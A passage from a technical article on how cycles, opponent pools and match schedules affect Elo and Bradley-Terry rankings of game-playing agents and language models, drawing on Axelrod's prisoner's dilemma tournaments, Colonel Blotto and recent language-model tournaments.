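The size of each part of the log-odds matrix is the square root of the sum of that part's squared entries. A ratio above 1 means the cyclic part is larger. The A-B-C example scores about 1.8. The 55% example scores about 0.8 and so counts as mainly transitive, even though Elo ranks its best agent second. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that the top of a ranking is right.

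### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues also extended Elo so that it can represent cycles. In the simplest version, each agent has its usual rating *r* and two further numbers, *x* and *y*. The log-odds of *i* beating *j* are

rᵢ − rⱼ + (xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ)

The new term changes sign when the two agents swap places, as it must. Each agent's *x* and *y* can be drawn as an arrow from a common centre. The term is positive when *j*'s arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from *i*'s, and its size grows with the length of each arrow. Three arrows of equal length, a third of a turn apart, make a perfect cycle. In the A-B-C example, arrows about 0.9 long and ratings 26 Elo points apart reproduce all three win rates exactly. If the results are additive, every arrow can have zero length, which leaves ordinary Elo.

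Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on eight Go programs: seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. Three of the eight formed a cycle. One AlphaGo version used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which proposes moves.

| | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
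| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while multidimensional Elo picked the right one in all three. Across all eight programs, the total error in the predicted win rates (the square root of the summed squared errors) fell from 0.85 with Elo to 0.35 with multidimensional Elo. Much of that improvement was to be expected, because multidimensional Elo used three numbers per agent and so had up to 24 numbers to fit 28 pairings.

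Bertrand and colleagues ran a more demanding test, hiding 20% of the pairings in a wide range of payoff matrices and comparing how well different methods predicted them. Their own method gives each agent a strength *u* and a consistency *v*, and sets the log-odds of *i* beating *j* to vᵢvⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ). A very consistent agent reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent agent has close results against everybody. The method can represent the agent that beats everyone 55% of the time by giving it a high strength and a low consistency. If all the consistencies are positive, the stronger agent is always the favourite, so cycles are possible only if negative values are allowed.

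On average, this method predicted the hidden pairings better than multidimensional Elo, while using fewer numbers per agent. The gain was largest in games known for cycles, such as Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields. On matrices of pure noise, using more numbers per agent made the predictions worse. An organiser who reports a multidimensional rating should therefore show that it predicts pairings left out of the fit.

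### Elo settles down even when there are cycles

Hamilton and colleagues show that Balduzzi and colleagues are only partly right to call Elo "meaningless" in cyclic games. If each pair's win probability and chance of being matched stay fixed, and the matches connect all the agents, then exactly one set of ratings has an expected change of zero after the next match, with or without cycles. Under running Elo updates, the ratings hover around these values, which are the same as the Bradley-Terry fit. In a round robin between A, B and C, they are the familiar 1023, 1000 and 977.

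But the fixed point depends on who plays whom. Hamilton and colleagues prove that unless the results are additive, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. If A and C never meet, A settles 147 points above B, and B settles 147 points above C. If A and B never meet, B settles 147 points above C, and C settles 70 points above A, which moves A from first to last. With additive results, both schedules would have given the same ratings. So when ratings stop moving, that shows enough matches have been played, but it isn't evidence that the results are free of cycles.

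### Evidence from Go, chess and other games

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue that cycles are most common among players of middling strength. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling at that strength. They reason that people enjoy games in which practice improves results and several styles of play are viable. Styles that counter one another produce cycles among average players. Among the strongest players, few styles remain viable and skill decides most matches. Cycling is also limited among the weakest players, because few strategies lose to every other strategy.

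Czarnecki and colleagues measure the width by finding an equilibrium, a mixture of agents that no agent in the pool can beat on average. (The rating method Nash averaging uses the same idea.) The agents in that mixture form the top cluster. Removing them and repeating the calculation gives the next cluster, and so on. An agent that beats all the others forms a cluster alone. Rock, paper and scissors would form a cluster of three.

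For most of the games, which included noughts and crosses, Connect Four and a 3×3 version of Go, the researchers generated about 1,000 agents from standard search programs. They varied the programs' random seeds and how far ahead they looked, and added some that were trying to lose. The StarCraft II agents came from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that game. In every game that people play, the clusters were largest in the middle of the skill range. In Blotto, they kept growing towards the top, because the best players have to mix more and more strategies.

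"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each strategy first uses its stones to spell out an identifying number. The two strategies then look up which of them is supposed to win and play accordingly. No sensible player would do this, so the proof has little bearing on real tournaments. Language models in a negotiation or a debate exchange far more information than that, so the same construction would probably work there, and in principle almost any pattern of results is possible. Only measurement can show how common cycles are among the agents people actually build.

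Non-transitivity is also highest at middle ratings in human games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) analyses one billion games between human players, using both the clusters and a count of rock-paper-scissors triples. Non-transitivity peaked at the same ratings as the number of players. The paper links this to how hard chess is to play, but having more players at those ratings also creates more chances to find a cycle, real or accidental. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, but uses just over 10,000 games, which is a small sample for estimating win rates between many kinds of player.

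Some games also produce more cycles than others. Bertrand and colleagues fitted their two-number model to 4.7 million chess games between strong players on the website Lichess and to 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II. The chess results were fully transitive when they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. The StarCraft II results were not fully transitive even among pairs with more than 200 games.

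If language-model tournaments follow the same pattern, a ranking should be most reliable in separating strong agents from weak ones and least reliable in ordering the middle. Even the strongest agent in a pool may still be in the wide part of the spinning top, where cycles are common, because the narrow tip represents nearly perfect play and nobody knows how far the best current negotiators or debaters are from that.

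### Ten language models in 22 social games

Some of the best evidence on language models comes from He and colleagues, whose SOCIALGYM tournament put the same models through many kinds of contest in 2026. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma3 (27B, 12B and 4B), Qwen3 (32B, 4B and 1.7B) and Qwen2.5-3B. Stronger models already existed, so the pattern in the results is more informative than the standings.

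The rules of each game, not a judge, determine who wins. In two-player games, every pair of models met equally often. In hidden-role games, one model filled every seat on a team, and each pair played both sides equally often. In free-for-all games, every seat went to a different model, and each pair at the table counted as one comparison. Each model played 54 episodes of most games, and the whole tournament had 4,588 episodes. Four of the 22 games reward cooperation, and He and colleagues scored those separately. For the other 18, they fitted Bradley-Terry ratings with an average of 1000, using about 3,700 comparisons per model.

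GPT-5-mini came first with 1122, followed by GPT-4o with 1066. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, came last with 922. The order changed a good deal from one family of games to another.

| Game family | Competitive games | Correlation with overall ranking | Correlation expected if only noise differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden roles | 6 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Social strategy | 2 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Matrix games | 4 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
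| Bluffing | 4 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Economic | 2 | 0.04 | 0.82 |

The last column comes from a check for noise. He and colleagues split each family's episodes into random halves, rated the models on each half and compared the two rankings. Closer agreement between the halves means that chance can explain less of the reordering. The rankings for matrix games (short contests such as rock-paper-scissors), bluffing games and economic games differed from the overall ranking by much more than chance would produce. In bluffing games, for example, the small Gemma3-4B came third and Gemma3-27B came last. The economic ranking is the weakest of the three results because it is based on two games and only GPT-5-mini stood clearly apart from the other models.

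The hidden-role games supplied 43% of the competitive episodes, which partly explains why their ranking matches the overall one so closely. When He and colleagues gave the five families equal weight, the resulting ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with the original.

Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three games, and its behaviour explains two of those results. One is Sheriff, where merchants can bribe an inspector to let contraband through. When a bag came with a bribe, Qwen3-1.7B inspected it 84% of the time and GPT-5-mini only 20%. Taking the bribe earned GPT-5-mini slightly more gold than an inspection would have, but the smuggler gained even more, and the game ranks players by gold.

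In Insider, players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word that one of them, the insider, already knows. The insider has to help without being noticed, because everyone loses if nobody finds the word. Qwen3-1.7B's players asked such poor questions that the insider usually had to be the one to say the word, which made Qwen3-1.7B better at the game than GPT-5-mini. Its players caught the insider in 76% of the games in which the word was found. GPT-5-mini's players found the word together and caught the insider in only 26% of such games.

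The third was the Minority Game, in which players try to choose the less popular action. Choosing at random is an equilibrium, so an erratic player loses little.

This satisfies the precondition for cycles, because which skill matters depends on the situation, and a weakness in one contest can be an advantage in another. But it is not itself a cycle, since the ten models could have a perfectly additive order within each game and a different order in each one.

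### What the opponent check can miss

He and colleagues also tested additivity directly. They sorted each model's opponents into three groups: more than 30 points above it, within 30 points, and more than 30 points below. They then compared its win rate against each group with Elo's prediction. This gave 25 win rates, because some models had no opponents in one or two of the groups. Of these, 21 were within 2 percentage points of the prediction, and the largest differences were 4 percentage points. GPT-4o won 38% of its comparisons with GPT-5-mini instead of the predicted 42%, and Gemma3-4B won 51% instead of 55% against weaker opponents. Chance could explain both differences. Fitting ratings separately against the top three, middle four and bottom three models changed a model's rating by 8 points on average. He and colleagues conclude that a model's rating depends little on which opponents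 it faces.

This is good evidence against one kind of failure, in which a model beats weak opponents but loses badly to strong ones, or the reverse. It is much weaker evidence against cycles. GPT-4o-mini, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-32B had ratings of 1019, 1019 and 1008, so each counted as similar to the other two. If the three had formed a cycle, with each beating the next 70% of the time, each model's wins against one rival would have offset its losses to the other, leaving its win rate against similar opponents close to 50%. The actual rates were 52%, 52% and 49%, which are consistent with either a strong cycle or no cycle at all. The spinning-top result also suggests that cycles are most likely in the middle of the table.

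The fitting method also guaranteed some of the agreement. In any Bradley-Terry fit, each model's predicted total of wins matches its actual total, apart from a small effect of the penalty that He and colleagues used to keep ratings moderate. All nine of GPT-5-mini's opponents fell into the weaker group, so its predicted 68% had to match its actual 68%. For the other models, a shortfall against one group must be offset by a surplus against another. Each model therefore has one fewer independent comparison, which leaves about 15 real tests out of 25.

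The check also pools 18 games, so if three models form a cycle in bluffing games and the opposite cycle in matrix games, the two can cancel out.

A finer test would use the results for individual pairs. There are 45 pairs of models, with roughly 400 comparisons each, and they form 120 triangles. If all the comparisons were independent, a cycle in which each model beat the next 55% of the time would differ from zero by more than three standard errors. The real margin is smaller because comparisons from the same free-for-all game are related, but a cycle with 70% win rates would still be easy to detect.

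### Telling a real cycle from noise

Chance alone produces many apparent cycles. If three equally good agents play an odd number of matches per pair, so that each pair has a winner, two of the eight equally likely combinations of winners are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. A tournament of ten equally good agents has 120 groups of three and should show about 30 cycles by chance. A count of cycles alone is therefore not evidence of real ones, especially in the middle of a ranking, where agents are close in strength.

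To check whether the cycles could be due to chance, the organiser fits Bradley-Terry ratings to the real results, uses them to simulate the same schedule a few thousand times, and compares the number of cycles in the real tournament with the numbers in the simulated ones. The Bradley-Terry model ranks the systems in a single order, so any cycles in the simulations arise by chance. The size of the cyclic part is a better statistic to compare than the number of cycles, because it gives more weight to lopsided results than to narrow ones.

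The number of matches needed depends on how strong the cycle is. In the A-B-C example, the three scores around the triangle (win rate minus one half) add up to 0.5, whereas without a cyclic part they would add up to zero. With ten matches per pair, the standard error of that sum is about 0.26, so the evidence is borderline. With forty, it is about 0.13, and the sum is clearly above zero. If each system beat the next only 55% of the time, it would take about 300 matches per pair for the sum to reach three standard errors. Hamilton and colleagues needed more than 1,000 games per pair to get a precise value of their measure in simulations of rock-paper-scissors, although a clear indication appeared much earlier.

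Showing that results aren't additive is easier than showing a cycle, which requires every link to be above 50%. The case for a cycle therefore depends most on its weakest link, which in the example is C's 60% win rate against A. If the two agents were equal, C would still win six or more of ten matches 38% of the time, so ten matches provide almost no evidence about that link. C would win sixty or more of a hundred less than 3% of the time.

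Real cycles should also repeat across different sets of matches. To check this, the organiser can split the matches into random halves, as He and colleagues did for their rankings, and calculate how far each pair's result departs from the Bradley-Terry prediction in each half. The organiser then checks whether the same pairs depart in the same direction in both halves. If the departures are noise, the halves will agree only by chance.

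A search through 120 triangles will nearly always find one that looks significant. It is safer to treat the most striking triangle as a hypothesis, fix the number of new matches in advance, and have its three agents play again.

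## How the opponent pool shapes a ranking

In a round robin, an agent's score is its average result against the opponent pool, and a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the agents in the same order as those averages. Because agents do well against different opponents, the ranking depends on which agents are in the pool. In the A-B-C example, B wins 70% of its matches against C and A wins only 40%, so each new entrant that plays like C raises B's average relative to A's. If enough of them enter, B overtakes A, even though neither agent has changed.

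Adding very few agents to the pool can change a ranking. For example, the new agents might be clones, which have the same results as another agent in the pool and split their matches against that agent evenly.

| Pool | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 55% | 50% | 45% | A, B, C |
| The same plus one clone of C | 50% | 57% | 47% | B, A, C |
| The same plus three clones of A | 52% | 38% | 54% | C, A, B |

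Adding one clone of C to the pool moves B from second place to first and leaves C last. With two clones of A, A and C tie at 52.5%, and a third puts C first.

### How much of the pool has to change

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of the pool that play like A, B and C, and count a match between two copies of the same agent as 50%. A's lead over B is then

(0.5 − 0.3)*a* + (0.7 − 0.5)*b* + (0.4 − 0.7)*c*

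The shares add up to 1, so this simplifies to 0.2 − 0.5*c*. A therefore ranks above B when copies of C make up less than 40% of the pool. By the same method, B ranks above C when copies of A make up less than 40%, and A ranks above C when copies of B make up more than 20%. Each agent makes up a third of the original pool, which satisfies all three conditions.

Changing the pool can change the ranking even without a cycle. In an earlier example, A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. If copies of C make up a fraction *c* of the pool, A's lead over B in average win rate is 0.05 − 0.4*c*, so A ranks above B only if *c* is less than an eighth. Adding copies of C helps B only because B beats C more often than A does.

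No choice of shares can reverse the order of two agents if one does at least as well as the other against every member of the pool, including the two agents themselves, because every term in the sum is then zero or positive. If strong stochastic transitivity holds in the pool, every pair of agents meets this condition, but a newcomer that breaks the pattern can still reorder the others.

Only exact additivity guarantees that changing the pool leaves both the order of the ratings and the gaps between them unchanged. Without it, the gaps can change even if the order doesn't. In the earlier example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%, but the fit predicted only 78% for A against C. With ten copies of B in the pool, they report, that prediction falls to 63%, because most of the results the fit has to match are now against B. With an unlimited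 number of copies, it would fall to 57%, which is what A's and C's records against B imply on their own.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-documented case of a ranking that depends on its pool began in 1979, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A match lasted 200 rounds, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each.

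Each of the fourteen entries played the others, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, won with an average of 504 points per match. A program by Tideman and Chieruzzi averaged 500, and one by Nydegger averaged 486.

The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first, and they scored close to 600 against one another. Their order therefore depended on their scores against the other seven, and mostly on two of those, Downing and Graaskamp, which Axelrod called the kingmakers. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against each of them. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 601 against Downing but only 310 against Graaskamp, while Nydegger's scored 158 against Downing and 433 against Graaskamp.

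*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores, so readers can rank the programs again with any of them left out.

| Left out | Tit-for-tat | Tideman and Chieruzzi | Nydegger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Downing | 2nd | 6th | 1st |
| Graaskamp | 2nd | 1st | 5th |
| Both | 8th | 3rd | 1st |

Tit-for-tat stays in first place if any other single opponent is left out. The two kingmakers, Graaskamp and Downing, finished only ninth and tenth. If Downing had not been entered, Nydegger's program might have been the one people discussed for the following decades.

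Rapoport and colleagues also tested the result by splitting the fifteen programs into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways, and having the three group winners play a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, but it won only 11% of these tournaments, compared with 30% for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program. The margins were tiny, though. In a final with Nydegger's program as the third player, Tideman and Chieruzzi's would beat tit-for-tat by 1,796 points to 1,795. The margins are also tiny when the eight nice programs play only each other. Tit-for-tat finishes near the bottom, but all eight totals lie between 4,789 and 4,794. Leaving out the kingmakers gives stronger evidence, because the margins are much larger. Without Graaskamp's program, for example, Tideman and Chieruzzi's leads tit-for-tat by 226 points.

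The paper also reranked the programs by the number of matches in which they outscored their opponent. Tit-for-tat came last because it can never outscore an opponent. This is an effect of the scoring rule and would appear in any pool.

Axelrod knew that the opponent pool affects a ranking. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) wrote that "the results of a single tournament are not definitive", and he held a second one with 62 entries. Tit-for-tat won both tournaments. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first if anyone had entered it, but came 24th in the second.

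Part of the reason was an entrant called Tester, which defects in the first round to see how the opponent responds. If the opponent ever retaliates, Tester cooperates and then plays tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defects every other round. Because it never defects twice in a row, tit-for-two-tats never punishes it. Tester finished 46th, so it was another weak entrant that affected the order near the top.

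Axelrod constructed six hypothetical tournaments, with very different mixes of the same programs, to test how robust tit-for-tat's second win was. Tit-for-tat won five and came second in the other. It also did best when he simulated a series of future tournaments in which each program's number of copies grew or shrank according to its score. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that wasn't nice, eventually died out in that simulation because it had scored well against weaker programs that disappeared first.

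These tests could only reweight programs that people had already written. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original code running again and added new opponents. With the original pool, tit-for-tat won 63% of 25,000 reruns and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so the outcome depended partly on luck. The researchers then added every combination of one to four of 209 other strategies, running about 78.8 million tournaments. Tit-for-tat won between 61% and 85% of them, depending on how many strategies were added.

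But four newcomers make up only 6% of such a pool. When all 209 joined, the highest-ranked original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Machine learning had produced most of the programs above it. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a similar result for a pool of 176 strategies, in which tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repetitions.

Knight and colleagues point out that the second tournament was especially favorable to tit-for-tat. The entrants had read about the first tournament, and many of them wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated well with it. A published ranking can shape the next pool of opponents in this way, and the same could happen on a leaderboard whose entrants study the current leader.

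### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, added language models to this kind of tournament. Most pools started with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After every round robin, the strategies with above-average scores gained copies and the others lost them. Each tournament ran for five of these phases. The models could see the match history and the chance that the match would end after each round, which was 10% in the runs compared here.

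Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini played in two different pools under that rule. In the first, they mostly faced the classic strategies. The second had 20 agents: four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, a random player, and a program that estimates its opponent's strategy by Bayesian updating.

| | Mostly classic strategies | Mostly language models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 copies at the start, 2 at the end | 4 at the start, 6 at the end |
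| GPT-4o-mini | 2 at the start, 3 at the end | 4 at the start, 3 at the end |

GPT-4o-mini did better in the first pool and Gemini did better in the second. GPT-4o-mini was the more forgiving of the two. After an opponent had exploited it, it cooperated again 47% of the time in the second pool and 16% in the first, compared with 9% and 3% for Gemini. So a change of opponents also changed how the models played, which a table of fixed win rates doesn't allow for. An organiser who reweights old results assumes that each agent will treat a given opponent the same way whoever else is in the tournament, which is reasonable if agents remember nothing between matches, as here.

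Win-stay, lose-shift, one of the classic strategies, gives a cleaner comparison because its code stayed the same. It repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. In a pool with two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, it grew from two copies to six and finished first. When the newer pair replaced those models, which changed only four of the 24 starting agents, it stayed at two copies.

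Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. Match lengths were random, and some strategies made random choices. When rounding left too many agents, they removed the surplus copies from the lowest scorer, so a strategy could lose several copies over a small difference in points. The results fit the argument about pools, but chance could also explain them, especially the difference of one copy in the first pool. The paper's most dramatic result, in which Gemini took over two-thirds of the population and GPT-4o-mini died out, came when they raised the chance of a match ending after each round to 75%. That changed the game as well as the players' behaviour, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pool.

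A model's result still depends on its opponents when it is tested against a large set of old strategies. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports that language models matched the best classic strategies, but this result applies to the fixed set of 240 opponents used in the study.

### People and models in Colonel Blotto

Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) compared pools more deliberately in *Not Yet*, using three tournaments of Colonel Blotto. Each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match. The first tournament had 205 human entries. The second added one entry from each of several popular language models. The third had 207 human and 207 model entries, from models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

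The top of the ranking was fairly stable. People took all the top ten places in both tournaments that included models. The allocation that won the first two tournaments came fourth in the third, but it finished only seven points behind the winner over 413 matches per entry.

The pool made more difference to which kinds of allocation did well. Dagaev and colleagues grouped the entries by how many strong states they had, meaning states with more than 11 trips. This table gives the average number of states that the human entries won per match.

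| Strong states | Human pool | Half-model pool |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.36 | 5.62 |
| 7 | 4.47 | 5.58 |
| 6 | 4.57 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 4.66 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 4.76 | 4.54 |

The order is completely reversed between the two pools. Entries that concentrated on a few states did better against people, while entries that spread out did better against the mixed pool, probably because many models divided their trips almost evenly. About 27% of the model entries had just one strong state, compared with 7% of the human ones. Giving up one state and putting 12 trips into each of the others beats an even split in nearly every state.

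The tournaments counted matches, so winning eight states was worth no more than winning five. In a regression that controlled for entrants' backgrounds, entries with five strong states earned the most match points in all three tournaments, with estimated advantages of 34, 41 and 44 points over near-even entries. Entries with four or fewer strong states had an advantage of 23 points in the human pool and none in the half-model pool. The change of pool therefore reordered the entries below the best group, but that group stayed on top.

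These comparisons have two weaknesses. The top row of the table is based on very little data, because only about three people in each tournament chose eight strong states. The human part of the pool also varied slightly, because entrants could submit a different allocation each time, although most changed little.

### How pools become lopsided

Pools of language models seldom reflect a deliberate choice about which opponents matter. Developers release models at different rates, and a developer with many small open models can fill a large part of a pool with closely related models. In the third Blotto tournament, 47 of the 207 model entries came from six Qwen models and nine came from Google's single model. Dagaev and colleagues had planned for about eight entries per model, but some models produced invalid allocations, and the organisers replaced these with entries from randomly chosen models.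 The ten models in SOCIALGYM, the tournament of 22 social games, came from three developers.

Strong models may also be missing because they are expensive or the organisers have no access to them. Their absence can change the ranking of the models that did take part. A missing model might have been the only one able to exploit the current leader, or one that the leader would have handled unusually well.

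Once a developer withdraws a model, new agents can no longer play it. If the organisers delete its old matches, they change the pool for every agent that played it. In the A-B-C example, deleting B would move C from last place to first. If they keep the matches, older agents' ratings depend partly on opponents that newer agents never met. A Bradley-Terry fit can connect the two groups, but the comparison then relies on additivity.

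A pool can also be less varied than its size suggests. Axelrod found that scores against just five programs predicted the overall averages in his second tournament with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Knight and colleagues got 0.96 in their rerun. A weighted panel of five opponents would therefore have produced roughly the same ranking as all 63.

### Should copies count?

One could reply that copies belong in the pool. If four-fifths of the agents in a marketplace run on the same model, a buyer should care mostly about how its own agent does against that model, and a ranking that counted the model once would mislead the buyer. Lanctot and colleagues argue similarly that, in tests made up of many tasks, a method that ignores copies of a task leaves the evaluator no way to give important tasks more weight.

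This is a good argument for weighting opponents by how often people will meet them, but not by how many versions each developer entered. A developer with six entries may have fewer users than a developer with one. The right weights also depend on the setting, since the agents that haggle over used furniture may not be the ones that negotiate supply contracts.

Usage shares also change. In the earlier marketplace, where most agents were copies of A, C was the best choice. If people notice this and switch to C, B does better than A once copies of C make up more than 40% of the market. A ranking weighted by this year's usage could therefore go out of date partly because people act on it.

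Counting every entry equally also lets developers improve their rank without improving their agent. The owner of B would benefit from entering copies of C, and the owner of C from entering copies of A. This works when an agent does better against the added opponents than its rivals do. Adding weak opponents wouldn't work as well, because they give everyone easy wins. A developer's flagship model might do better than its rivals against the developer's smaller models if their shared training makes them predictable to it, though this would have to be tested.

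The best solution is probably to treat the weight given to each opponent as a separate decision. If organisers publish the whole payoff matrix, a user who knows how often each opponent is likely to appear can weight the results accordingly, and a user who doesn't can see how much the ranking depends on the weights. Ratings based on equilibrium play remove the effect of exact clones, but their weights come from the equilibrium rather than from how often each opponent is likely to appear.

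### Testing how much a ranking depends on its pool

The simplest test is to leave out one agent at a time, which requires no new matches. The organisers delete the agent's row and column from the payoff matrix, refit the ratings, and record everyone's new rank. They can then publish each agent's range of ranks beside its rating. In Axelrod's first tournament, tit-for-tat's range is 1st to 2nd, while Nydegger's program and Tideman and Chieruzzi's each range from 1st to 6th. In the A-B-C example, each agent comes first in one of the three reduced pools, a clear sign that the ranking depends on the pool.

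Leaving out one agent at a time can fail to show that a ranking depends on a group of agents. Tit-for-tat never fell below second place when one opponent was removed, but it fell to eighth when both kingmakers were removed. Similar models cause the same problem, because removing one of six leaves five with nearly the same combined influence on the ranking. It is therefore worth leaving out all of each developer's models together, or all the models built on the same base. With a small pool, the organisers can also leave out every possible pair of agents in turn.

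Reweighting keeps all the data but gives each family of agents the same total weight. The organisers average an agent's results within each family of opponents, then average across the families. In a Bradley-Terry fit, they can weight each match by 1/(*m* × *n*), where *m* and *n* are the sizes of the two agents' families. In the pool with three clones of A, treating A and its clones as one family and counting results within a family as 50% restores the original order, with A at 53%, B at 50% and C at 47%.

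The result depends on what counts as a family. Two agents built on the same model can play very differently if their prompts differ, and models from rival developers can play alike. Grouping agents with similar rows in the payoff matrix fits the definition of a clone more closely, but it requires enough matches to tell real differences between rows from noise. If grouping by developer and grouping by results give different rankings, the organisers should report both.

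A broader test ranks the agents again using random pools of opponents. The organisers build each pool by drawing families at random from the original list, allowing repeats, until they have as many as before. They do this perhaps a thousand times. A leaderboard's margins of error usually come from resampling matches or votes within a fixed pool, so they can be very narrow even when one extra entrant would change the winner. Resampling families measures how much the ranking depends on the choice of opponents, though only roughly if there are just three or four families.

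Organisers can also check whether one agent in each pair does at least as well as the other against every opponent. If so, no reweighting of the current pool will reverse their order. For other pairs, it helps to report how much of the pool would have to change to reverse the order, such as the 40% share for C that puts B above A. These calculations should allow for noise in the win rates, since a difference of one or two points against a single opponent may be due to chance.

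All of these tests use only opponents that have already played. In 1980, none of them could have shown how tit-for-tat would do against programs that machine learning produced decades later. To test against an opponent that nobody has entered, someone has to build it, for example by training an agent to beat the current leader.

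## How the schedule, the roles and the number of games affect a ranking

After choosing the pool, the organisers must decide which systems play each other, in which roles and how often. If results followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, these decisions would affect only the margins of error. Otherwise, the schedule can also change the ranking. In the A-B-C example, A fell from first place to last because it never played B.

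### Round robin, knockout and Swiss

A round robin of N agents needs N(N − 1)/2 pairings. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Who is a Better Player*, ran one with 20 language-model players, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, in each of five board games. A full cycle took 190 matches, and they ran three cycles of each game in different random orders because Elo ratings updated after each match depend on match order. The total was 2,850 matches, but any two players met only three times in each game.

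A knockout needs far fewer pairings, only N − 1 for N agents, because the loser of each match is eliminated. But it provides little information about the agents' strength, even the winner's. With eight agents, one that has a 70% chance of beating each rival has only a 34% chance of winning all three rounds.

The draw also affects who wins a knockout. Suppose A, B and C enter a four-agent knockout with D, which loses to everyone. A wins 61% of the time if it meets D in the semi-final and 28% if it doesn't. For C, the figures are 51% and 18%, so C with an easy draw is more likely to win than A with a hard one.

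Google's Kaggle Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a single-elimination chess exhibition among eight models, which took seven pairings and was meant as entertainment. Google based the ranking on a separate round robin in which every pair of models played more than a hundred matches, or at least 2,800 in total.

A Swiss tournament is a compromise between a round robin and a knockout. No agent is eliminated, and in each round the organisers pair agents with similar records. With N agents, about log₂ N rounds are usually enough to leave one agent with a perfect record.

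| Agents | Round-robin pairings | Swiss pairings | Knockout pairings | Opponents per agent in a Swiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 16 | 120 | 32 | 15 | 4 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 192 | 63 | 6 |

Swiss pairings are efficient because close matches are the most informative. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the information from one match is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the favourite's chance of winning. A match with a 90% favourite therefore provides only 36% as much information as an even one.

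Strong and weak agents rarely meet in a Swiss tournament, so the ratings rely on additivity to compare them. The tournament can easily miss an agent that does well against its peers but loses to weak opponents. It is also poor at finding cycles, since a cycle only shows up if all three of its agents have played each other.

### A Swiss schedule tested against a round robin

*PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used a four-round Swiss schedule to rate 12 models as counsellors. Six were general models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and six were specialised for psychology. Each model held a session of 40 to 50 turns with each of 100 simulated clients. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then compared two counsellors' sessions with the same client. The counsellors never interacted, so this was closer to Chatbot Arena than to cross-play, but the scheduling problem is the same.

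Four rounds of the Swiss schedule covered 24 of the 66 possible pairs. With 100 clients and two orders of presentation, that took 4,800 comparisons instead of 13,200. This reduced only the judging, because every counsellor still had to see every client. In real cross-play, a Swiss schedule would also reduce the number of conversations.

To check the method, Chen, Wan and colleagues ran six of the models through both schedules. Each model took part in 600 comparisons under the Swiss schedule and 1,000 under the round robin, and the final ratings did not differ significantly between the two. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the main tournament because the Swiss schedule covered more of the possible pairings. Each model met three of its five possible opponents in the test, at 200 comparisons per pairing, but only four of eleven in the main tournament.

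The published ratings are also inconsistent with the win rates. They run from 44 for EmoLLM to 143 for GPT-5.2, and on the stated 400-point scale that 99-point gap means GPT-5.2 should beat EmoLLM 64% of the time. But GPT-5.2 won 82% of its comparisons overall, and EmoLLM won 5%. A finished Bradley-Terry fit has to reproduce each model's total wins, so these scores can't come from a finished fit. Perhaps the fitting procedure stopped too early, while the scores were still close to their starting value of 100. Two schedules could then produce similar scores partly because neither set had moved far. Comparing the two rankings, or the predicted win rates for pairs that the Swiss schedule left out, would be a better test of whether the schedules agree.

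### Adaptive matchmaking

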